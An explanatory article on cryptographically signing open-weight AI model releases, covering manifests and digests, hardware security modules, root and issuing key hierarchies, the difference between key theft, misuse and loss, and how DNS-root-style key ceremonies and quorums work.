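# Hardware security modules and key ceremonies for long-lived model release keys

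## What a release key does and how it can fail

A model release key is a private cryptographic key that an organization uses to sign the AI model files it publishes. Anyone who obtains the files, from any source, can use the matching public key to check that the organization signed them and that nobody has changed them since. This matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone may download. Publishers put these models on public repositories like Hugging Face, and users copy them to mirrors, company servers and laptops that the publisher never sees.

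Software vendors have signed their programs for decades, but model publishers began only recently. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released the first stable version of its model-signing tool in April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) explained in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that signing is needed because the team that trains a large model is generally not the team that uses it, and a repository does not show whether an uploaded model matches what its makers intended. Sharif points out in a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that TLS, the encryption behind secure web addresses, protects a model on its way to the user but not after it arrives. TLS also does not help if someone altered the copy on the server before the download.

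### Digests, keys and certificates

Signing starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length fingerprint called a digest. The widely used SHA-256 produces 32 bytes whether the input is a one-line text file or a terabyte of weights. It processes the input in blocks and mixes each block with the result so far, so changing any single bit gives a different digest. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) lists the properties that make a digest a safe stand-in for its file: it is very hard to find two inputs with the same digest, or to work back from a digest to an input that produces it. An attacker therefore cannot feasibly craft a poisoned weight file that matches the digest of the real one.

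A digest alone is not evidence of where a file came from, because an attacker who replaces the file can also replace the digest printed next to it. To provide that evidence, the publisher needs a pair of keys. The publisher uses the private key to compute a signature from the digest, and anyone with the public key can check whether that private key produced the signature for that digest. Nobody can feasibly compute the private key from the public one, so the publisher can share the public key freely and only has to keep the private key secret.

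Users still have to know whose public key they have. A certificate is a short document that binds a public key to a name, usually for a limited period. It is signed by whoever vouches for the binding, which may be a commercial certificate authority or the publisher itself. Certificates can also form a chain. A publisher may keep an offline root, a top-level key with no network connection, and use it only to certify the issuing keys used for routine signing. Users then need to recognize only the root.

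### From a terabyte of weights to 32 bytes

A released model consists of many files: the weights, usually divided into shards, plus configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into units the model can process. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the problems with the two obvious ways of signing these files. If they are signed as one large package, the publisher must re-sign everything after a small change, and users must read the whole package to check any part of it. Signing each file separately lets people combine validly signed files that never belonged together.

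The usual solution is to list all the files and their digests in a manifest, then sign that list once. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) turned this into a standard format in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. An OMS signature is a separate file stored beside the model, so signing doesn't change the weights. The file holds the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check it, such as a certificate. The format supports bare keys, any kind of certificate, and signing without a long-lived key.

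The worked example here is a 1 TB release, the size of a trillion parameters at one byte each. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported a release of this size from the French company Mistral in October 2026. A copy of another large model, Kimi K3, on Hugging Face is 1.56 TB in 118 files, most of them shards of about 17 GB. At that shard size, a 1 TB release has 59 shards, and about 20 small files bring the total to about 80.

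1. The publisher's machine reads all 80 files and computes a 32-byte digest of each.
2. It writes every file's path and digest into a manifest. The result is a text of roughly 10 kilobytes.
3. It hashes the manifest in turn and sends that one 32-byte digest to the device or service that holds the release key, which returns a signature of 64 bytes.
4. The publisher uploads the weights together with the small file that contains the manifest and signature.
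5. After downloading, a user checks the signature with the publisher's public key, hashes the 80 files again and compares the results with the manifest.

The sizes in step 3 assume ECDSA signatures on the P-256 curve with SHA-256. According to Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026), this is the default throughout most of Sigstore, the open-source signing project that the OpenSSF tool builds on. Larger ECDSA keys are normally used with digests of 48 or 64 bytes.

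Nearly all the work is in step 1, and users repeat it in step 5. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that hashing 10,000 models of 50 GB each takes 50 to 100 hours on ordinary processors, or 6 to 12 minutes per terabyte. Gan and Ghodsi report a slower case, up to 26 seconds for a model with 1.6 billion parameters. If each parameter takes four bytes, that model is 6.4 GB, and a terabyte would take more than an hour at the same speed. A publisher can shorten the wait by adding processors. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a separate digest for each file, partly because machines can then compute the digests in parallel.

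None of this involves the hardware security module (HSM), the tamper-resistant device in which many organizations keep such keys. The HSM receives only 32 bytes, one 31-billionth the size of the release, and would receive the same number of bytes for a model ten times as large. A slow HSM can therefore sign very large models.

Verification can detect small changes to a signed model. Red Hat's engineers signed a model from IBM's Granite family, deleted one small configuration file and ran the check again, and it failed with a signature mismatch. The user also has to specify whose signature to expect, because a valid signature is worth very little if nobody knows who owns the public key. According to its documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the OpenSSF tool, therefore has a default method for signing but none for verifying, and the user must name the key, certificate or account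 that should have signed.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature establishes origin and integrity by showing that the holder of a particular private key signed this list of files and that the files on the user's disk match the list. CoSAI describes the guarantee as lasting from when the producer assembled and signed the files until the user verifies them. This includes the time the files spend in the repository. Someone who breaks into the repository can withhold a model or serve an old signed version in place of a new one, but cannot alter the files without the check failing.

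A signature guarantees nothing about what happened before signing. If someone poisoned the training data or an insider swapped a weight file beforehand, the signature will still verify. CoSAI therefore advises producers to sign files as soon as they exist, and it states that signing does not inherently guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A publisher can add signed statements about test results, but the signature only shows who made them, so the user still has to trust the publisher that they are true.

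The organisation that signs a model may not be the one that trained it. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model just before publishing it in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The example in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* instructions is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained and NVIDIA redistributes. A successful check shows that NVIDIA published the files, but is no evidence that they match what Meta released. The example's version tag contains the words "tool-calling-fix", which suggests that they may not.

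A signature does not protect files missing from the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through the templates and configuration files around a model, which many projects leave unsigned and edit freely. The attack fails if the publisher signs the whole bundle and the user verifies all of it when running it. This adds little work, since a few extra lines in the manifest do not change the size of what reaches the signing device.

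Conversion is harder to deal with. Many people who run models on their own machines use quantized copies, in which a third party has stored the weights at lower precision to save memory. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 GGUF* (2026) is one such copy, at 865 GiB against 1,454 GiB for the original. Its bytes differ from the original's, so its digests do too, and no signature on the original covers it. The converter could sign the copy, but a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored file just as validly, as Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. They examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face and found none that recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion and compare the bytes. In a small trial, they reproduced seven of eight files byte for byte after supplying two settings that the model descriptions left out, so better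 records would help outsiders check conversions. Until then, a publisher's most direct remedy is to make and sign the popular conversions itself.

### Why keep one key for years

Weights stay in use long after their release. The 2025 signing tool's documentation uses BERT, which Google released in 2018, as its demonstration model, and NVIDIA still distributes Llama 3.1, released in 2024. By the time someone checks the files, they may have passed through several mirrors, and the person checking them may have no contact with the publisher. The OMS signature is a small separate file, so it can accompany every copy. To verify it, the user also needs a public key or certificate that they have good reason to associate with the publisher.

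Users can more easily tell that a public key is genuine if it has not changed. NVIDIA's instructions tell users to download the company's certificate from the NGC service, which also supplies the model and the signature. An attacker who controlled that service could replace all three together. A first-time user would notice nothing, but the check would fail for a user who had saved the certificate a year earlier. Much of the value of a long-lived key comes from users already having it. They have stored the public key in scripts, in deployment policies and on machines with no internet connection, and an impostor would have to change it in all those places. Each replacement of the key reduces that value, because users must decide whether the unfamiliar key is genuine.

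A key that people trust for ten years remains worth stealing for that whole time. A chain of certificates partly reduces this risk, since the publisher can replace its issuing keys often and keep the root key constant, but the security of the whole chain then depends on the root key.

### Theft, misuse and loss

A release key can be stolen, misused or lost. These failures require very different remedies, so it is useful to distinguish the terms.

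*Key theft* means that an attacker obtains a copy of the private key. The attacker can then sign anything on any computer, and the publisher has no record of it. Anyone who still trusts the key will accept the forgeries. A signature alone also has no reliable date, so once the theft is discovered, users cannot tell genuine earlier releases from backdated fakes unless an independent record shows which signatures existed before the theft. The publisher has to persuade every user to stop trusting the key, including those who saved it because it never changed.

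In *key misuse*, the attacker leaves the key in place and gets the legitimate signing system to sign something it shouldn't. A stolen staff login or access to the files before the publisher hashes them may be enough. The signing device offers little defence by itself, because it receives only a 32-byte digest of the model, and a poisoned model's digest looks like any other. Unlike theft, misuse ends when the publisher shuts the intruder out, and if the signing logs are intact, the publisher can identify the bad signatures and warn users against only those.

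Even specialists confuse key leaks with key misuse. CoSAI's paper cites the attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, as a case of leaked signing keys. In that attack, discovered in 2020, intruders planted malicious code in the company's build process, and SolarWinds' own system signed the result. This was key misuse, which a device that prevents key extraction would not have stopped.

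*Key loss* means that nobody can use the key any more. A device may fail without a backup, or the people who knew the access codes may have left. Users can still verify old releases, since that takes only the public key. But the publisher can't sign its next release or a statement naming a successor key. It has to announce the new key through channels that an impostor could imitate. Guarding against loss also makes theft easier, because every backup copy gives a thief another target.

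### Three arrangements for release signing

A publisher can keep the release key in its own HSMs, which sign on request without revealing the key. Its staff then have to guard the devices, back them up and eventually replace them.

With a key management service (KMS), a cloud provider holds the key, usually in its own HSMs, and the publisher's systems request signatures through an API. The publisher has no hardware to maintain, but anyone who gains control of an account with signing permission can also request signatures.

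Keyless signing uses a new key for each signing. A certificate that lasts only minutes ties the key to an account that an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, vouches for. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this as the default for models, with a public log of signatures so that users can still verify a release after its certificate expires.

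## Holding the release key in the publisher's own hardware

A publisher keeps its release key in its own HSM mainly to prevent theft, since an intruder who takes over the signing computer cannot copy the key. The alternative is to store the key in an ordinary file. According to Toradex's *Secure Boot Image Signing for NXP iMX With HSM-Backed Keys*, a guide for makers of embedded devices, the company's build software by default reads its signing keys from files on the build computer, where anyone with enough access can copy them.

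The arrangement also suits users who need to check signatures offline for years. If they have saved the public key or root certificate, they can check a signature on an isolated machine, or after the publisher has shut down the site that hosted the model.

A publisher that owns its HSM can sign without an outside account, in a locked room with no internet connection, and no cloud provider or identity provider can stop it by suspending a login. Cloud key services also hold keys in HSMs, so they too protect keys from being copied. Ownership adds control over who can reach the device, but the publisher then has to do all the work that a provider would have done.

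### How an HSM creates and uses a key

An HSM is a small computer with its own processor, memory and source of random numbers inside a protective case. Some are network appliances that serve many machines, and others are cards or USB tokens. Programs usually communicate with them through PKCS#11, a standard set of function calls for creating keys, logging in and signing. Each manufacturer supplies a software library, called a module, that translates these calls for its device. A publisher can therefore switch to another manufacturer's HSM without rewriting its signing software, although moving the key is harder.

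Setup begins with two login roles. A *security officer* prepares a token, PKCS#11's term for a store of keys, and sets the first PIN for its *user*. Only the user can sign, but the security officer can usually reset the user's PIN and log in with it, so separating the roles is a safeguard only if somebody would notice the reset. Devices also differ in which credential they require to create a key. Toradex has to supply the security officer's credential on the YubiKey, a USB security key, while the user's PIN is enough on SoftHSM2, a software imitation of an HSM for testing.

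Next, the operator asks the device to generate a key pair. The HSM draws random numbers, computes both keys, stores the private one and returns the public one, along with a handle, a number that programs use to refer to the private key without reading it. Every key has attributes that limit what the device will do with it. A *sensitive* key never leaves the device in readable form, and a *non-extractable* key never leaves through PKCS#11 even in encrypted form. Nobody can reverse either setting later. The device also records whether a key has been sensitive and non-extractable since it was created there, which distinguishes it from a key imported from a file.

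A key that can never leave an HSM is lost when the device fails, so many HSMs let the owner copy keys to a second HSM, encrypted under a wrap key that both devices hold. Owners often say that the key "cannot be copied out", which for a backed-up HSM means that it leaves only in encrypted form. Its secrecy then depends on who controls the wrap key.

To sign, a program logs in with the user's PIN, selects the key by its label and sends the 32-byte digest of the manifest. The HSM checks that the login is valid and that the key's attributes permit signing. It then computes the signature internally and returns it.

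The device's case protects the key from people with physical access. In *Windows 8.1 Secure Boot Key Creation and Management Guidance*, Microsoft architects Manan and van der Hoeven list tamper-evident seals, locks, alarms and switches that erase the keys when someone opens the case. They add that operators may have to inspect the seals and test the switches regularly. Seals are of little use if the device sits in a cabinet that nobody opens for five years. An accident or false alarm can also trigger the automatic erasure and destroy the key, which is another reason to have a backup.

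Most HSMs can also keep an audit log of logins, key creation and signatures. This log is useful to model publishers because they sign rarely. If a publisher released 12 models in a year and the log shows 13 signatures, someone has to explain the extra one. A software company that signs thousands of builds a week would find an extra signature much harder to spot. The check fails if the people who can sign can also erase the log, or if nobody reads it.

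### What FIPS 140 levels 2 and 3 certify

Buyers usually compare HSMs by their level under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic devices and software. Laboratories test a product against it, and the certificate gives one of four levels. Signing rules mostly refer to levels 2 and 3 of FIPS 140-2, the version that FIPS 140-3 is replacing.

At level 2, a device must show visible signs of tampering and check that an operator is entitled to a role, though several people may share that role's PIN. At level 3, it must identify the individual operator before allowing access and erase its unprotected keys in response to tampering. Manan and van der Hoeven recommend level 3 for the stricter login rules. A level 3 device may export a key in encrypted form, and HSM backups depend on this, so they overstate the restriction when they write that level 3 forbids exporting or importing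 keys.

Many HSMs can also require a quorum, such as three of five people with separate login tokens, before anyone can use a key. Level 3 requires only that the device identify each person. The level also depends partly on configuration, so a publisher can buy a level 3 device and run it in a weaker mode. Manan and van der Hoeven tell PC makers to set up their HSMs for either level 2 or level 3 operation.

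The certificate covers only the HSM, so it remains valid even if the owner keeps the PIN on a note beside the device. For a model publisher, the step from level 2 to level 3 matters most when a thief could steal the device, such as one holding a root key that is stored in a safe for years or carried between offices. Both levels are meant to stop an intruder on the network from extracting the key, but neither prevents someone with a valid login from signing.

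### An offline root and a replaceable issuing key

A publisher with a single release key has to keep it safe for a decade and also available for every release. A two-tier hierarchy splits these jobs between two keys. The offline root key only certifies issuing keys, while the issuing key, held in an HSM connected to the release system, signs the manifests. Each signature file includes the issuing key's certificate, so a user who has saved only the root certificate can check the whole chain.

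Commercial certificate authorities have to work this way. The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and software companies, lets its members use root keys only to sign certificates for the authorities below them and for a few internal purposes (*Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements*, 2026). Secure Boot, the PC feature that lets only approved software start, divides its keys similarly. According to *CSI UEFI SECURE BOOT*, guidance on a US Department of Defense site, the top key on each PC authorizes changes to the keys below it but isn't used to check boot files.

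A root key used this rarely can stay locked away. If each issuing key's certificate lasted 460 days, the current limit for commercial code signing, the publisher would need eight certificates to cover ten years. The publisher would take the root key out of the safe for a key ceremony about once every 15 months.

What the publisher has to replace depends on which key fails and how:

| | Lost: nobody can use the key | Stolen: an attacker has a copy |
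|---|---|---|
| **Issuing key** | The publisher certifies a new issuing key with the root. Old releases still verify, and users change nothing. | The publisher certifies a new issuing key, revokes the old one and re-signs every release still in use. Users keep the root but need the revocation notice and the new signature files. |
| **Root key** | The issuing key works until its certificate expires. By then the publisher needs a new root, and every user has to install it. | The publisher creates a new root and issuing key and re-signs everything. Every user has to remove the old root and get the new one from a source that the attacker doesn't control. |

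Re-signing takes relatively little work because the weights do not change. A publisher with 50 releases of 1 TB each would upload 50 new signature files of about 10 kilobytes each, or half a megabyte in all. If it first rehashed all the weights, that would add five to ten hours at the speeds Spoczynski and Melara estimated.

Reaching the users is much harder. Someone who verifies models on an isolated machine may never receive the revocation notice, and would then accept forgeries until the stolen key's certificate expires, or longer if the attacker can backdate the signatures. Short-lived certificates limit that period, but a user who checks an old release later needs evidence that the publisher signed it before the certificate expired.

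A lost root is easier to recover from than a stolen one. If the root is lost, the publisher can still sign an announcement of the new root with the issuing key. Users' software won't accept the new root automatically, but users can check the signature and have good reason to believe the announcement. If the root is stolen, the attacker can certify their own key and sign a rival announcement, so neither announcement proves which root is genuine. The publisher should therefore back up the root but guard the copies against theft. The issuing key may need no backup, because the publisher can certify a spare in a second HSM without copying either key.

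AlmaLinux's *Secure Boot Key Generation and Handling* describes a key hierarchy in use. AlmaLinux, a free Linux distribution, puts the certificate of its top key into its *shim*, the small program that PC firmware starts first and that then checks the rest of the system. AlmaLinux signs its software with a second key, which it can replace without replacing the shim on every computer. But it created both keys on 13 March 2024, and both certificates run until 2034, the ten-year maximum that shim's reviewers allow. Nothing forces AlmaLinux to replace the signing key before then, so a thief who stole it today could use it until 2034 unless AlmaLinux noticed.

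AlmaLinux also creates its keys in software. Its staff boot a computer from a freshly checked system image, install a few tools and permanently disconnect it from the internet. They generate both keys there, save them as password-protected files and import the signing key into a YubiKey. Several key holders receive encrypted copies of both keys on USB drives that erase themselves if someone tries to break in, and store the drives in safes or bank deposit boxes.

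This protects well against loss, since AlmaLinux can buy another YubiKey if one breaks, but less well against theft. The keys existed as files, and nobody can prove that no stray copy survives. AlmaLinux encrypts each file so that any one of the chosen holders can open it, and the holders share access to the file's password, so one dishonest holder could use the key alone. AlmaLinux also acknowledges that it has yet to decide what happens when a key holder leaves.

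### Signing a model through PKCS#11

The OpenSSF tool can use a key in any suitable PKCS#11 device. Sigstore supplies PKCS#11 support as an optional component that the publisher installs alongside the basic tool. A version written in Go, *model transparency go*, has one command for a bare key (`pkcs11-key`) and another for a key with a certificate (`pkcs11-certificate`). Its standard builds lack PKCS#11 support, and the builds that include it run only on Linux.

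For the 1 TB release in the earlier example, signing with an issuing key in an HSM goes as follows:

1. The operator connects the HSM and gives the tool the model's folder, the issuing key's certificate and a PKCS#11 address. This is a line of text that identifies the token and the key.
2. The tool hashes the files and writes the manifest on the ordinary computer, as before.
3. It loads the manufacturer's module, logs in to the token with the PIN and finds the private key.
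4. The HSM signs the manifest's digest and returns the signature.
5. The tool writes the signature file, including the issuing key's certificate.

Users don't need an HSM or PKCS#11 software to verify the model. They use the root certificate, as they would if the publisher had kept the key in a file.

The weak point is the PIN in step 3. Sigstore's *PKCS11 Tokens* describes how to supply the PIN to cosign, a related tool that signs software containers. The operator can put it in the key's address or in a setting on the computer, and otherwise cosign asks for it when signing. Automated systems need the PIN stored somewhere, and Toradex warns that passing it in through a setting reduces the exposure without removing it. Toradex also says that every YubiKey ships with the same PIN and management key, and that a reset restores those defaults.

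An intruder who finds the PIN on the signing computer can have the HSM sign a poisoned model without obtaining the key. AlmaLinux sets its YubiKey to require the PIN for every signature but not a physical touch, so software that has the PIN can sign with nobody present. A distribution that builds packages all day may have little choice but to sign this way. Model publishers usually have few enough releases for a person to type the PIN each time, which limits an intruder to the moments when someone is signing.

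Using PKCS#11 also does not prove that hardware is involved. Toradex uses largely the same procedure with SoftHSM2, which stores its keys in ordinary files, and the resulting signatures look the same to anyone who checks them. A user who cares how the publisher holds its key needs separate evidence, such as an attestation, which is a statement signed with the HSM manufacturer's key that the device generated the publisher's key and will not export it.

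### How NVIDIA signs its models

NVIDIA is the clearest example of a model publisher with a durable signing identity. It has signed models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, marks signed versions with a badge, and describes itself as the first major model hub to offer signatures on hosted models. Users have to run the signature check themselves. NIM, NVIDIA's packaged software for running models, automatically performs only a checksum test, which NVIDIA describes as complementary to the signature check.

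NVIDIA says in its announcement and verification instructions that it signs all the models it publishes in NGC. But in the software-development chapter of its AI Enterprise security white paper, it says only that it has started signing models there and aims to eventually sign them all. The white paper may simply be older.

None of these three documents discloses where NVIDIA keeps the private key. The announcement mentions a private signing key and the instructions explain how to obtain the matching certificate, but neither mentions an HSM, a cloud service, an offline root or how many people must approve a signature. NVIDIA may well have all these protections, but an outsider can confirm only that a model carries NVIDIA's signature, not that the key is well protected.

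Few other model publishers have described a durable key in public. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, gives NVIDIA as his example of a publisher that signs its models, and adds that checking signatures when a server loads a model is still manual work. The check need not be slow, since in his measurements hashing the files during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. Until servers routinely check signatures, many users won't benefit from a publisher's careful handling of its key.

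### What operating-system and firmware vendors have to do

Operating-system and firmware vendors have had longer to work out how to hold such keys. Manan and van der Hoeven wrote for PC makers, who each need a platform key (the top Secure Boot key on a PC) and a key for signing firmware updates. They think an HSM is probably the most suitable and secure place for both. Smart cards and the security chips built into PCs can also hold keys, but they are slow, have little storage and may offer no backup. They advise against keeping keys in software, even on an encrypted disk. Their paper gives advice and adds no requirements. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot Key Creation and Management Guidance* (2025) extends advice on the same questions to Windows 10, Windows 11 and recent server versions.

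Some of the advice carries over directly to model releases. PC makers may need access to their keys for up to 30 years, even though the platform key will probably never be needed again once the PC has shipped. Under this advice, they should still keep the platform key safe, much as a model publisher would keep an offline root key, and should not also use it for firmware updates. If a thief took a key used for both, the manufacturer would lose its means of installing a replacement. On some devices the update key is burned permanently into a chip, so a stolen key can never be replaced.

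PC makers also have to decide how many products should depend on one key. A single key for the whole company is simplest, but its theft exposes every PC the company has made. A key for each PC limits the damage to one machine but would require millions of separate firmware updates. Manan and van der Hoeven recommend one key per PC model. A model publisher could certify a separate issuing key for each family of models under one root, so users would still need to save only one certificate.

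Their checklist gives PC makers the choice of setting up their own secure authority or finding a partner to generate and store the keys, and it marks the partner as the recommended option. This counts against self-held keys. The experts regard an HSM as the best device but evidently doubted that every manufacturer should run one.

Most PCs trust Microsoft's keys from the factory, so a Linux distribution that wants to boot on them without extra steps asks Microsoft to sign its shim. Reviewers first examine the request in public, using the questionnaire in *shim review*. One question asks how the applicant manages and protects its keys. It suggests HSMs, smart cards, disconnected vaults and physical safes as possible answers, but sets no minimum. The question is useful because it makes distributions describe their arrangements publicly, which no comparable process does for model publishers.

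Microsoft has set firmer conditions. Its signing rules allowed only staff in trusted roles to back up, store or recover the keys, according to a Rocky Linux forum thread, *UEFI Secure Boot / Shim / HSM*. Microsoft has since revised the rules. *Microsoft UEFI Signing Requirements* (kevintremblay, 2021), a post that Microsoft keeps updated, dates the current version from 20 October 2025.

The questionnaire also covers a side effect of keeping one key for a long time, which is that old signatures remain valid. An applicant that reuses the top certificate from its last shim has to add the digests of its old, vulnerable boot loaders to a block list, or the new shim will still accept them. A model publisher that discovers a backdoor in an old release likewise has to tell users which digests to reject, because the signature on that release will verify for as long as they trust the key.

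The choice of key inside the shim also affects how easily the signing key can be replaced. *Generate custom version of shim*, from the network operating system VyOS, describes a planned shim containing the public key from the developers' HSM, so that PCs would recognize their software without users importing a key by hand. If that key signs the software directly, replacing it means building a new shim and getting it signed. AlmaLinux avoids this by embedding the key one level above the signing key.

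Software vendors that buy commercial code-signing certificates have the strictest rules. Since 1 June 2023, the CA/Browser Forum has required them to keep their private keys in hardware certified to at least FIPS 140-2 level 2 or an equivalent. They may own the hardware, use a cloud service or hire a signing service. Before that date, buyers of ordinary certificates could use an uncertified USB stick or memory card if they promised to keep it apart from the signing computer between sessions. Certificate authorities must protect their own keys at level 3.

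The authorities also have to verify that each customer complies. Among other methods, they can send the customer a device with the key already inside, check an attestation from the manufacturer, or accept an auditor's report. A commercial certificate is therefore backed by an outsider's check for evidence of the hardware, which a publisher's own certificate lacks.

Certificate lifetimes have also become shorter. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) cut the maximum life of a code-signing certificate from 39 months to 460 days for certificates issued from 1 March 2026, and the June 2026 version of the requirements keeps that limit. Signed software may stay in use much longer than its certificate lasts, so the signer can obtain a timestamp, a signed statement from an outside authority that the signature existed on a certain date.

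Users can check a timestamp long after the key that signed it has been retired. Under the rules for timestamp keys, an authority may use a key for only 15 months and must remove it from the HSM within 18, but the matching certificate can last 135 months, or just over 11 years. The authority may still keep backup copies of the key. A model publisher could handle its issuing keys in the same way but destroy the backups too, so that no copy of a retired key could be stolen.

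These limits don't apply to a publisher that runs its own root, because the forum's rules cover only certificate authorities whose roots software suppliers distribute. Such a publisher can decide how long its certificates last and how securely to store its key, and nobody checks either. Software vendors accept the forum's conditions because operating systems automatically recognize commercial certificates when a program is installed or run. Operating systems do not generally check model weights, and NVIDIA's users have to fetch its certificate themselves. A commercial certificate is therefore less useful to a model publisher than to a software vendor, and its main benefit may be the outside check on how the publisher stores its key.

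## How a key ceremony and a quorum work

A publisher that runs its own root has no outside auditor, but it can produce its own evidence by holding a key ceremony. In a key ceremony, a small group follows a written script to create or use an important key, while witnesses watch and sign a record of each step. This procedure helps the group catch mistakes before anyone relies on the key. The record also lets people who were not in the room, including staff who join years later, check how the key was created.

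The best-documented ceremonies protect the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names like example.com into network addresses. Signatures on its top-level directory, the root zone, let computers detect forged entries. Two organizations split the signing, much as a publisher would between an offline root key and an issuing key. Verisign signs the root zone with a key that it replaces regularly. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which works under contract to the internet's coordinating body, ICANN, holds the long-lived root key that authenticates Verisign's key. PTI keeps copies of the root key at two facilities, in Virginia and California. Once a quarter, it unlocks an HSM at one facility and signs Verisign's keys for the following quarter.

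### Who takes part

PTI, which publishes its rules under the name IANA, divides access so that nobody can reach and use the root key alone. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) lists the main roles. KSK stands for key-signing key, the DNS term for the root key.

| Role | What the person does or controls | What the role helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| **Ceremony Administrator** | Runs the script and holds a guard key needed for every safe deposit box | Improvised steps. The administrator cannot open the safes. |
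| **Internal Witness** | Watches and attests that the group followed the script | An administrator entering the ceremony room alone or skipping a step unseen |
| **Safe Security Controller 1** | Knows the combination of the safe that holds the HSMs | Anyone else taking an HSM |
| **Safe Security Controller 2** | Knows the combination of the safe that holds the unlocking cards | One person opening both safes, since nobody may hold both controller roles |
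| **Crypto Officer** (seven per site) | Holds the key to a box containing one unlocking card | PTI's staff using the root key without outsiders |
| **Recovery Key Share Holder** (seven in all) | Keeps one share of the wrap key, usually in a bank | PTI's staff decrypting a backup on their own |
| **System Administrator** | Repairs equipment and holds the codes for doors and alarms | A technical fault stopping the ceremony. This person needs escorts to enter the safe room. |
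| **External Witness** | Observes, with no access of their own | Insiders agreeing on a false account |

A routine signing takes at least nine people: the two administrators, two Internal Witnesses, a controller for each safe and three Crypto Officers. The Crypto Officers and share holders come from outside PTI, ICANN and Verisign. No contract obliges them to attend, so PTI needs spare people in both roles.

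Few model publishers could staff all this. The ceremony in CCAT's *Offline Root Ceremony Playbook*, written for an astronomical observatory, needs only an operator and a witness. It creates a root key and an issuing key on two USB-sized HSMs, which is close to what a model publisher would need.

### From the script to the sealed bags

A key ceremony starts with a script. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes one that includes exact steps for activating the HSMs, witnesses' initials and timestamps. At CCAT, the witness reads each command aloud before the operator runs it. CCAT also lists the results that must stop the ceremony, such as an active network connection, so that nobody has to argue about them while handling the root key.

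A rehearsal with spare devices and throwaway keys shows whether the script works. According to CCAT's playbook, finding a way to address the HSM's key that the software would accept took extensive trial and error, and several plausible forms failed in its run of 29 April 2026. Such problems are better found in rehearsal, because people who are improvising commands during a ceremony cannot follow the script, and the witness no longer knows what to expect.

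The group next checks the hardware. When PTI receives a new HSM, staff compare its serial number and the number on its sealed bag with those the manufacturer sent separately. This would reveal a device swapped in transit, unless someone had also forged the numbers. At later ceremonies, the group compares the numbers with the record of the previous ceremony. In the *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2014) of Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that also signs DNS data, the administrator reads out the HSM's bag and serial numbers while an outside witness checks them against the previous script. Without this comparison, a thief could open the bag and reseal the device in a new one unnoticed.

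Software needs the same treatment, since a malicious signing program could show one digest on the screen and send another to the HSM. The DNS root ceremony uses a laptop that starts from a read-only disc. In Packet Clearing House's *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2012), a witness records the disc's 64-digit checksum so it can be compared with the one from the first ceremony, and the staff show that the laptop has no internal storage. CCAT checks a list of SHA-256 digests covering every file on its supplies drive. These checks can't show that the original software wasn't malicious, so PTI publishes the whole disc image for outsiders to examine.

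Three Crypto Officers then unlock the HSM, which generates the key pair, and the administrator reads the public key's digest aloud to the witnesses. Anyone who later receives a public key can compare its digest with the one in the witnesses' notes. CCAT's procedure calls for writing the digest on two sheets of paper and having the witness silently check both against the screen. The digest isn't secret, but the silence is meant to keep operators from getting used to reading values aloud, since they might then read out a PIN near someone's phone.

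PTI then backs up the new root key. The HSM encrypts it under the wrap key, and staff put two copies for each site on smartcards or backup HSMs. They restore the key on the other HSMs in the building, and couriers carry the remaining copies to the second site. PTI doesn't use the key until every copy has arrived. If it loses track of a copy on the way, it treats the key as compromised and never uses it, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). A model publisher should copy this order, because it can discard a key easily only before users have saved it.

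Smaller organizations have less rigorous options. Bernat, in *Offline PKI using 3 YubiKeys and an ARM single board computer*, puts the same root key on two YubiKeys and the issuing key on a third. His log shows the root key being imported into both YubiKeys, so it first existed outside the hardware, as AlmaLinux's keys did. CCAT generates its root key inside the HSM, but its script has no step for backing up the key, so CCAT will need a new root if the device fails.

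After the backups are made, the root key certifies an issuing key, which is the purpose of the hierarchy. CCAT generates the issuing key on its second HSM and exports a request containing only the public half. The operator then swaps the devices, and the root key signs the request to produce a certificate valid for ten years. The script allows only one HSM in the laptop at a time, because with two connected the software might send a command to the wrong one. At the DNS root, Verisign supplies the request. Before PTI signs it, a Verisign representative whom the participants know can read the request's digest aloud, in person or over a loudspeaker phone. PTI's software can also trace the request back to the previous one.

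Participants make a test signature before anyone depends on the ceremony's result. When PTI sets up an HSM, the group signs a duplicate of that day's request to test the device and the officers' cards. A model publisher could sign a small text file clearly marked as a test, then verify the signature on another computer with the root certificate and the software its users run. The text should be harmless because its signature will be as valid as any other.

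Before anyone leaves PTI's facility, staff seal the HSMs and unlocking cards in signed, numbered bags and return them to separate safes. CCAT's script is weaker because it puts the root HSM in the same envelope as the paper with its PINs. A thief who took the envelope could sign as the root. Keeping the HSM and the PINs in separate envelopes in separate safes would fix this at little cost.

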